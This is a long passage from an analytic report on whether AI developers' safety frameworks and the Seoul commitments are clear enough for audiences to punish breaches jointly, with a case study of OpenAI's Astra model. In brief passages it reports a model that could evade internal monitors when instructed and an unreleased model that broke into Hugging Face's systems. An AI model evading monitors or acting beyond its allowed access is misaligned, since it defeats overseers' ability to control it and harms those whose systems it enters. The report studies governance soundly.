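3. It has a recognised interpreter to settle unclear wording, as the diamond and cotton trades did.
4. It is stable. The rule stays the same between the act and the judgment, and audiences expect it to last long enough to repay the cost of enforcing it.
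5. It applies alike to all. The same conduct under the same promise gets the same verdict, whichever developer is involved and whoever is judging.
6. It is acceptable to the audiences needed. Each audience whose help is necessary would rather enforce this rule than have none.

The second test is demanding because a customer who is sure that a developer broke its word may still not want to be the only one to leave. The customer also has to believe that investors and employees will read the rule the same way, and that they expect the customer to do so too. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a group therefore tolerates much less uncertainty about a rule than any one member would alone.

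No rule can list every case in advance, so the second test usually depends on the third. Hadfield and Weingast's examples of an interpreter include a court and the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. They argue that the interpreter should have no interest in the outcome and should listen to evidence and arguments from the people affected. Buyers with unusual needs will trust a rule more if they can explain those needs in a dispute. The interpreter should also give reasons in public, so that others can predict the next decision.

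The fourth test is that an audience deciding whether to give up something today must believe the rule will still be there later, even though a developer choosing what to do today needs to know only today's rule. The overlaps of 0.07 and 0.31 needed for joining assume that the rule lasts forever. If it had a one-in-ten chance of lapsing for good in each period, the follower would need an overlap of about 0.16 and the leader about 0.7. At one in five, no overlap would be high enough for the leader.

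The fifth test goes somewhat beyond the model, which has only one seller. Hadfield and Weingast require that a verdict not depend on who applies the rule, or people would have to predict the judge's preferences as well as the rule's meaning. By the same reasoning, a verdict should not depend on who is accused. If audiences excuse a popular developer for conduct they would punish in an unpopular one, neither developer can learn from the other's case what it may do.

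The sixth test protects only people whose help is needed to enforce the rule. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, a peasant, to a market where two elite buyers can deter the seller from cheating by themselves. The elite could then enforce a rule that allows the seller to cheat the peasant. If enforcement also required the peasant's help, the rule would have to protect the peasant.

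Their proof shows that a rule with a single clear meaning is sufficient for collective punishment, but not that every rule with some ambiguity must fail. They expect "potentially sharp" limits to how much ambiguity a group can tolerate, but they did not calculate them. A rule that fails one of the six tests may therefore still support joint punishment, but is less likely to.

### What audiences can see

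Hadfield and Weingast assume that everyone can observe everything the seller does. Of their assumptions, this one probably fits AI developers worst. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how these companies build, evaluate and safeguard their systems. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a safety test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders often need these details to work out whether a model reached a threshold, and so whether the developer had to respond.

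Disclosure has recently worsened. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on the information they publish, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the range. The index attributes this to these companies having a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to earn a high one. If so, reputation affects what they disclose, but only up to a point. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers rarely report frontier models' results on responsible AI benchmarks.

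Few frameworks commit companies to checks that would reveal a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found almost no commitments to internal audit. OpenAI's framework required outside validation of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether the company followed the framework. The Emirati company G42 did promise independent internal audits of compliance. It scored only 25 per cent on this item because checking compliance doesn't establish that the precautions work. That is a fair criticism of G42's risk management, but a compliance audit is still the right check for finding a broken promise.

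The model roughly shows how much visibility matters. The seller saves 5.5 coins by cheating and loses 8.1 if both buyers leave, so it stays honest only if it expects cheating to lead to a joint boycott at least 68 per cent of the time. If the buyers discovered only half of its breaches, even a perfectly clear rule would not deter it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The auditors would compare a company's conduct with its own safety policies, with regulations and with good practice in the industry. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct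 finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems.

Such audits would help, but they would not make conduct visible in the way the model requires. Customers and journalists would see the auditor's conclusion, perhaps shortened, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would read the full report. To report that a company complied with its framework, an auditor must also decide what the framework means. Audiences would therefore have to trust the auditor's reading of the rule as well as its account of the facts, so the auditor would need to meet the standards for a recognised interpreter.

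### False accusations

The model also leaves out false accusations. Hadfield and Weingast assume that a buyer never complains about conduct it privately considers acceptable, so nobody uses the threat of a boycott to extract a better deal. But AI developers have rivals who would gain from their disgrace, and critics who oppose their work for reasons unrelated to any pledge.

False accusations weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding. With the numbers used here, a seller stays honest only if cheating raises the chance of a boycott by at least 68 percentage points. If buyers punish 90 per cent of real breaches but also boycott an honest seller 30 per cent of the time, the difference is only 60 points, and the seller cheats. Campaigners who treat every doubtful act as a broken promise can therefore reduce a developer's reason to keep its promises. A recognised interpreter would also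 help, because audiences could wait for its decision before reacting to an accusation.

### Whose help is needed

In the model, both buyers must take part in the punishment. But AI developers face audiences of very unequal power, and one audience alone may be able to deter them. The US Commerce Department's order suspending Claude Fable 5 did not need the support of customers or employees. If one government is powerful enough and a developer can predict what it will punish, the other audiences don't have to agree with it. But the developer then has a reason to respect only the parts of its pledge that this government cares about.

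When punishment requires several audiences but not all of them, each may hope that the others will do the punishing. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this free-rider problem but conjecture that it would be milder in their model than in most, because a buyer who doesn't join in makes everyone less confident in the rule and so loses some of its own protection. This is less convincing for a large crowd, where nobody notices whether one small customer stopped buying.

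A deeper difference is whom the rule protects. Buyer B punishes a wrong against A because the same rule protects B from the same seller. A customer who uses an AI model to draft contracts gets no comparable benefit from punishing a developer for weak safeguards against biological weapons. The customer would suffer in a disaster, but so would people who had never bought anything from the company. The customer's private standard may mostly concern price, reliability and data security, and so overlap little with a safety rule. Employees may care more about the safety rule itself, and investors may care because a disaster would reduce the company's value.

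People don't always calculate this way. Hadfield and Weingast cite experiments in many cultures in which participants paid to punish someone who had broken a norm, although they gained nothing material from it. Audiences that are angry enough about a broken pledge may act with less overlap than the model requires. They can also talk to each other before acting, an advantage the model's buyers lack.

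### Is an obvious breach enough?

Some theorists would expect audiences to rely on focal points rather than anything as elaborate as the six tests. A focal point is an option that stands out so clearly that people choose it without discussing it, as when two people who have lost each other in New York both go to Grand Central station. Hadfield and Weingast describe how the economist Robert Sugden used focal points to explain property conventions that nobody designed. On this view, audiences need only a rough idea of unacceptable conduct, and some breaches will be so flagrant that everyone recognises them. A crisis can also help audiences agree on what is unacceptable. Weingast had earlier argued that citizens can restrain a government only if they agree on which parts of a constitution are worth defending, and that this agreement typically forms in a crisis.

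Hadfield and Weingast reply that meeting at a station is an easy problem, because both people are better off as soon as they make the same choice. Buyers lose something by boycotting a seller, so they need a reason to take part as well as a signal to follow. But Hadfield and Weingast agree that some cases are obvious. They expect any two buyers to judge a complete failure to deliver in the same way, just as Bernstein's hay dealers agreed that hay should not smell bad. If each of five audiences has a 95 per cent chance of calling an act a breach, all five will call it one 77 per cent of the time, even if they judge separately.

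The model partly supports the case for a rough standard. If a follower needs an overlap of only 0.07, a rule that covered flagrant breaches alone could still be worth enforcing, provided someone was willing to go first. A short list of plain prohibitions might then work better than a long framework whose meaning audiences dispute. One example would be a ban on releasing an AI model without any safeguards after it has crossed a stated threshold.

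A list of obvious breaches would deter only those breaches. A developer that knew what was on the list could release the model with weak safeguards instead of none, much as the merchant's agent sold the cargo to his cousin instead of stealing it.

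## Reading developers' safety frameworks for what would count as a breach

The leading developers' frameworks run to about twenty pages each and mix promises with explanations, forecasts and hopes. A developer breaches a particular clause rather than a whole framework, so anyone who wants to accuse or defend it must find that clause and restate it as a rule that conduct can either satisfy or violate. Some clauses are easy to restate this way, but in others almost everything depends on what the developer itself decides.

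### Six questions about a clause

1. Who must act? A named officer or committee is better than "we", because outsiders then know whom to ask.
2. What triggers the duty? It may be a date, an event such as a release, or a finding that a model is dangerous. If it is a finding, it matters who makes it.
3. What act is due? Publishing a document, withholding a model and stopping a training run are acts. Taking a risk seriously is not.
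4. By when? Without a deadline, a developer that has done nothing can reply that it is about to start.
5. What could an outsider see?
6. How much does the clause leave to the developer's judgment? Words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "aim to" are the usual signs.

The answers can be combined into one sentence of the form "If the trigger occurs, this person must do this act by this date." A breach occurs when the trigger has occurred and the person has not done the act by that date.

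The answer to the fifth question depends on the audience. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the company's Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to showing at least 200 employees unredacted versions of its main safety reports. Staff may therefore be able to recognise a breach that customers and journalists can't see.

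Readers also need to check the rest of the document, which may contain exceptions. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits Google to assessing dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment. A footnote allows the company to skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers. Someone who had read only the main text might call the skipped assessment a breach.

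The word "or" in a commitment can also affect what counts as a breach. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards in line with the descriptions in its reports or to report noteworthy changes. Weakening a safeguard is therefore not a breach in itself, although the company also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from adding much risk. Weakening a safeguard without reporting it would be a clearer breach.

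### A firm clause and a discretionary one

Anthropic states in its policy, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is the company's account of the dangers its models pose and why it has decided to go ahead with them. It covers every publicly released model and some internal ones, and includes the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve it. Reports are due on a schedule, each within six months of the last, and anyone can check the date.

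Anthropic is therefore in breach if six months pass after one Risk Report without another. Two observers who checked the dates would reach the same verdict, and each would expect the other to reach it. Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not promise in that clause to publish the result.

Anthropic still decides which internal models are risky enough to include and what to redact, although it must disclose that each redaction exists. A report could also be on time but badly reasoned, and the third-party review would not catch this because it covers procedure rather than outcomes.

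Google's clause on warning governments is much looser. If the company assesses that a model has reached one of Google's critical thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", then "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so will help make frontier AI safer.

Google makes the finding that triggers this duty. It also decides whether the risk is material, which information is relevant, which authorities are appropriate and whether sharing would help, and it has no deadline. Outsiders probably couldn't tell a confidential warning from no warning. Even a leaked memo showing that Google had found such a risk and told nobody might not establish a breach, because Google promised only to aim to share information. The memo would also have to show that Google never intended to share it.

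OpenAI's promise of outside tests for its safeguards has a similar structure. The company will arrange them if it decides that a deployment warrants them and if high-quality testing is available. To breach this clause, OpenAI would have to conclude that both conditions held and then not arrange the tests.

The firm clause here covers a publication schedule, while the discretionary one covers a danger to the public. There is an obvious reason to expect this pattern, though two clauses don't establish it. A company controls when it publishes a report, so it can safely promise a date. It doesn't know in advance how dangerous its next model will be or what it would have to give up to keep a strict promise about that model.

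### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines how much such documents commit developers to do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, first published the study in December 2025 and later revised it. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it published the score, the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check its work.

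The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The study's composite, which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, came to 54 per cent, three times the median. That suggests companies could improve a lot by copying each other, although no company has shown that it can keep all of these promises at once.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A full definition combines a severity with a probability. A company might accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model causes a thousand deaths. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm without giving a probability.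 Even an outsider who knew the exact remaining risk couldn't tell whether it was too high.

The study gives several other reasons why outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept its commitments. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, so nobody can check whether the right ones were installed. The study concludes that the frameworks may work better for a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

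The scores are based on what the frameworks say, not on how companies behave. A company may be careful despite having a vague framework, or may ignore a precise one. The authors also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgment. A low score doesn't prove that a framework is unenforceable, because many of the criteria cover whether a company promises good risk management rather than whether it promises anything clearly. The scores also predate the current versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks, which date from April and July 2026.

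### One test result under three frameworks

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a copy of a well-protected company network. The testers' only instruction is to shut the network down. The model finds a flaw nobody knew about, writes code to exploit it and shuts the network down without further help.

Under OpenAI's framework, this result reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical threshold is harder to apply. A model can reach it by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, but this result involved only a single network. A model can also reach it by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The result fits this second description if the strategy was novel, and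 careful readers could disagree about whether it was. At High, OpenAI may continue developing the model under suitable security, whereas at Critical it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

A model crosses Google's one critical threshold for cyberattacks by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The test shows only what the model did to one network. To work out the expected harm, Google would also have to estimate who would use the model, how often they would succeed and how well defenders would respond. It would probably conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but the test alone isn't enough to show that.

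Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage from a position of trust, and one concerns the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks. The result might count as evidence about the risk of sabotage, but it does not cross any threshold by itself. Anthropic may still have rules about hacking elsewhere, because it describes the policy as one part of its approach to safety and covers other concerns in its usage policy and some legal requirements in separate documents.

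The table compares the three frameworks. It leaves out Meta and xAI, which also publish frameworks.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the result cross a threshold? | High: yes. Critical: arguable. | Probably, if Google expects severe additional harm. | No. The policy has no cyber threshold. |
| What must follow? | High: security controls now, and safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until Critical standards exist. | Security that Google considers adequate. Before external release, a safety case and a review of the remaining risk. | Nothing specific to cyberattacks. Risk Reports continue on schedule. |
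| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The board can reverse the decision. | The "appropriate governance function". | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. |
| What would be a breach? | High: release without safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient. Critical: further development without Critical standards. | External release before the review found the remaining risk acceptable. | Nothing that follows from this result alone. |

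A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share some basics. All three cover biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google promise to test new frontier models before releasing them. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. METR lists the timing of evaluations among the common elements of such policies.

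All three also leave the interpretation of their promises to people inside the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about what its policy means, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether its framework covers a model when that is unclear. Neither is a recognised interpreter like the cotton trade's Board of Appeals, where each side of the market chose an arbitrator.

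The three frameworks differ most on whether the company must stop training. Suppose each company kept training the model for another month, released nothing and kept it secure. OpenAI would be in breach if it had classed the model as Critical and had not specified its standards. Google would not be, because its framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. Anthropic would have broken no promise about cyberattacks, because its policy makes none. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A newspaper could therefore run the same accurate headline about all three companies when only OpenAI had broken its word.

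The frameworks also differ on disclosure. OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major release, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic publishes its main reports on a regular schedule, with extra ones for some new models. Google's clause on warning governments applies only if Google itself finds a serious unmitigated risk. Four months without disclosure could therefore breach one company's framework but be normal under another's.

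### When a model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold

Something close to the hypothetical happened in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, it still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The same day, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting its framework.

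On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

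How one reads the clause determines whether the company had to halt development, and for how long. OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks after a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted a large run it had paused.

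If the duty to halt began on 1 September, OpenAI probably did not breach it, because the company says its new protections were already in place. The duty might instead be dated from 7 August, since the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical. In that case, a reader would have to decide whether smaller-scale work counts as "further development". The framework ties the halt to reaching the threshold, which supports the later date, but it does not address a period in which the company suspects that a model is Critical but hasn't yet decided.

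The word "specified" is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI said that a model like Astra must have safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from mounting serious attacks and quickly detect and contain the model's own unauthorised actions. These two requirements may be the Critical standard that the framework had called for. But the framework doesn't state how detailed the standard must be, or that OpenAI must publish it, so OpenAI could satisfy the clause with a private document that outsiders would not know about.

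OpenAI also wrote in its framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Two weeks before it classed Astra as Critical, it was still rewriting the document. Critics may reasonably hold the company to that sentence, but "we expect" is a forecast, so even if the new text was late, a reader applying the six questions would find no clear duty that OpenAI could have breached.

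The decision to release the model raises a different problem, because OpenAI's framework contains no figure against which to judge the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking when testers tried to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI also had other protections, including automated filters, monitoring and limited access to the most advanced abilities. But under the framework, OpenAI could have called a refusal rate of 80 per cent sufficient too. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection when the text was new. It considered the new version clearly better than the old one, but complained that the sections on safeguards generally stated no level of assurance and so were not much of a commitment.

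Outsiders learned a good deal about Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) even disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. This is strong evidence that OpenAI took its promise to disclose seriously, but much weaker evidence about its promise to halt, because the public still relies on the company's own account of which training it stopped and when.

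Outside researchers may eventually see more. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work as assessors inside the company, with provisions for publishing their findings. They will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could discover that a safeguard doesn't work, but that would not by itself show whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

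### Which document the law enforces

California law requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. According to the SaferAI study, a violation can cost up to $1 million, although it remains legally unclear what counts as one. For OpenAI, the relevant document is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet the baseline requirements of laws in California and the European Union. This document is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI applied to Astra, and the two overlap only in some areas.

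Anthropic likewise handles the California law's definitions in separate compliance documents. A journalist and the state's attorney general could therefore judge the same conduct against different Anthropic documents and correctly reach different conclusions. Anyone who accuses a developer of breaking "its framework" has to specify which document they mean.

### The developers' case for flexibility

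A serious argument for leaving clauses open is that nobody yet knows how to measure these dangers well. Google writes that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. It accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic says it can't yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

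OpenAI's experience supports them. The company once planned to check its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. It later called this approach flawed and replaced it with a closer assessment of each safeguard. If the original promise had been strict, OpenAI would have had to choose between using a bad test and breaking its word.

Another example is Astra, which scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. A framework that tied a threshold to a fixed score on the old test would have been very clear but not very informative. Cotton merchants could write a measurable standard into their rules because the qualities they cared about changed little from year to year.

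OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the argument to the company's newest rules. It describes safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face. OpenAI also expects its guidelines to evolve.

All this justifies flexibility about thresholds and safeguards, but not vagueness about who decides, how quickly a company must act or whom it must inform. SaferAI's composite reached 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on the analysis and evaluation of risk. The authors suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the analysis of AI risk may need methods that don't exist yet. But the median governance score was only 20 per cent, so most companies had not adopted practices that at least one peer already had.

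Google could make its clause on warning governments much firmer without claiming to know more about the science. It could still judge for itself whether a model poses a material risk to public safety, but promise to notify a named agency within ten days of deciding that one does. People could still dispute Google's judgment, but an auditor with access to a record of it could check whether the company sent the warning on time.

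## Testing the Seoul commitments as a common yardstick

Because developers' frameworks differ so much, a single text signed by every developer would be a better basis for judging them together. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to one. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first to have so many companies "all agreeing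 to the same commitments on AI safety".

Each company decides for itself much of what the Seoul commitments require of it, so an audience cannot judge all the companies by that text alone. It also has to consider the differences between their frameworks.

### What the signatories promised

The commitments consist of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The table below follows the wording of the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

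| Part | What every signatory must do | What each decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Explain later changes of approach in public. Follow current best practices, such as attacking its own models to find weaknesses. | What the framework looks like, and how far to take each practice. |
| I | Assess the risks of its models throughout their life, including before release. | Whether to assess them before and during training, and whether to use outside evaluators. |
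| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, give examples, and check whether models have crossed them. | Where the thresholds lie and what they measure. |
| III | Explain how it will choose safeguards and put them in place. | Which safeguards to use. |
| IV | Set out a process for models that reach a threshold. Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. | The process, and whether the remaining risk is low enough. |
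| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this, and take international standards into account. | How much to invest, and what to do about the standards. |
| VI | Keep to paragraphs I to V, and assign people and resources to them. | Who is responsible, and what resources are sufficient. |
| VII | Report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, and share more with trusted parties such as its home government. | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. |
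| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its compliance. | Whether outsiders take part at all. |

A shared duty can require little. Under Paragraph VIII, a company has to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so it could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

The duties also cover only frontier models, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read strictly, this exempts a company whose best model trails its rivals'. A company could even drop out of scope because a competitor released a better model.

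### Each company sets its own limit

Paragraph II matters most for a shared standard. Each company must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them. The text does not specify who judges this, so in practice the company does. A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies may measure different things.

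The Seoul commitments require each company to set a risk threshold, but they don't require companies to set the same one. Suppose companies A and B each train a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and neither has safeguards that work. A has set its threshold at this ability. B has set its threshold at 1,000 expected deaths a year and estimates that its model would cause 100. Under paragraph IV, A must not release its model, but B may. If both release, only A breaks the commitments, although the two models are equally dangerous.

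B would still have to explain how it chose its threshold and give examples of intolerable situations, so critics could read its reasoning and condemn it. But they would be judging B by their own standards and couldn't show that it had broken its word.

On 22 May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, with proposals to discuss before the French summit. They had already identified two abilities that could pose such risks: giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to determine where risks become severe.

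The companies' frameworks were due by the same summit as the governments' proposals, so the companies had to write their thresholds before there was a common one to adopt, and the two efforts were unlikely to match. China attended the talks but did not sign the governments' text, although Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, had signed the companies' text. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, welcomed the companies' commitments but said that thresholds "need to be interoperable".

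### Clauses that come closer to a common rule

The definitions end with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Here "breached" means that a model has crossed a threshold, not that a company has broken a promise. Because the sentence applies to every threshold, a strict reader could cite it against the many frameworks whose thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

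The sentence doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment. A company with all its test results may be able to apply a threshold that outsiders can't. For example, SaferAI notes that the draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version came out in August without them, so an outsider could check Grok 4 against the draft but not against the final version.

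The firmest promise, in Paragraph IV, is not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds. It makes no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, singled it out when he welcomed the commitments, describing it as a promise to halt dangerous models until companies can make them safe. The weakness is again that each company sets its own thresholds and judges the remaining risk. It could also raise a threshold to release a model, as long as it explained why.

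That duty to explain comes from the preamble. Outsiders can check compliance fairly easily by comparing two versions of a framework and looking for published reasons for the differences. SaferAI's researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. If they are right, those companies may have broken the Seoul commitments by failing to explain the changes, even if the changes were sensible.

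*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Anthropic therefore gave a reason, as the preamble requires. Whether the new policy is compatible with paragraph IV depends on how one reads the part of the preamble that lets a company's "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" evolve. This could mean that a company may revise anything in those paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy, or only that it may change how it keeps that promise. The narrower reading fits the word "commit" in paragraph IV better, but the words in brackets support the broader one.

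The references to outside standards add less. Under paragraph V, companies must "take into account" international standards and emerging best practice, which a company could do by reading a standard and rejecting it. Paragraph II is stricter, since thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, but only those the company's home government has joined. The obvious candidates, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, ban weapons without specifying how much an AI model may help someone build one.

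### The deadline of February 2025

The clearest clause in the commitments is the promise to publish a framework. It applied to every signatory, anyone could check whether a signatory had kept it, and the deadline was the French summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The deadline seems to have prompted many companies to adopt frameworks. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but METR had already counted twelve by March and counted the same number in December. If companies had been adopting frameworks at their own pace, the number would probably have kept rising.

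On 7 February, three days before the summit began, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists their addition as its only update and mentions no extension. Read literally, the deadline gave them three days to publish. A generous reading would allow them longer, but waiting until the end of 2026 would be hard to justify.

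Sources differ on how many of the twenty companies failed to publish. SaferAI names six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhang and colleagues, citing METR, count eight. The other two are IBM and Samsung, which METR lists separately from the six. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The count of six excludes them because it covers only companies with nothing comparable to show.

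The companies promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks, and METR says that IBM has not published one. If METR has described IBM's document correctly, eight is the better count of broken promises. Samsung has a stronger defence, because it published something called a safety framework and could argue that AI small enough to run on a phone isn't frontier AI. More transparency would not settle the question, because the facts about both documents are already public and someone still has to decide what counts as a framework.

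No improvement since then appears in the Future of Life Institute's evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026, or in METR's running list. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore give regulators a document that the public can't read, but this would not satisfy a promise to publish.

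The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter count to the original sixteen signatories and got a much worse result. After the deadline, its tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the companies that had failed some part of the promise, although METR lists both Meta and xAI as having frameworks.

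The failure rate among the original sixteen companies therefore depends on what counts as a safety framework, even though this clause is the easiest to check. Four companies (25 per cent) failed if almost any safety document is enough, six (38 per cent) if IBM's and Samsung's documents don't count, and ten (63 per cent) if a framework must contain everything the signatories promised.

Observers do agree that four of the original signatories breached the commitments by publishing nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. When Inflection signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said the company looked forward to discussing its framework at the French summit. If agreement about a breach were enough to trigger a penalty, these four should have suffered one.

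The Future of Life Institute's grades show no clear sign of a penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments. Mistral signed them and DeepSeek did not, but neither has published a framework and both received an F overall. Zhipu AI, which signed, scored 0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4, while Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, scored 0.87. Both received a D-minus for their safety frameworks. There is nothing wrong with these grades, because the index measures safety practices rather than honesty. But a customer who relied on them would not punish a company more for breaking its promise than for never making one. A company that cared only about its grade might therefore do better to sign for the good publicity and publish nothing.

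### Nobody to settle the meaning

The commitments name no court, committee or official to interpret them. They provide for governments and other "trusted actors" to advise on thresholds and receive confidential information, but give none of them the power to decide whether a company has complied.

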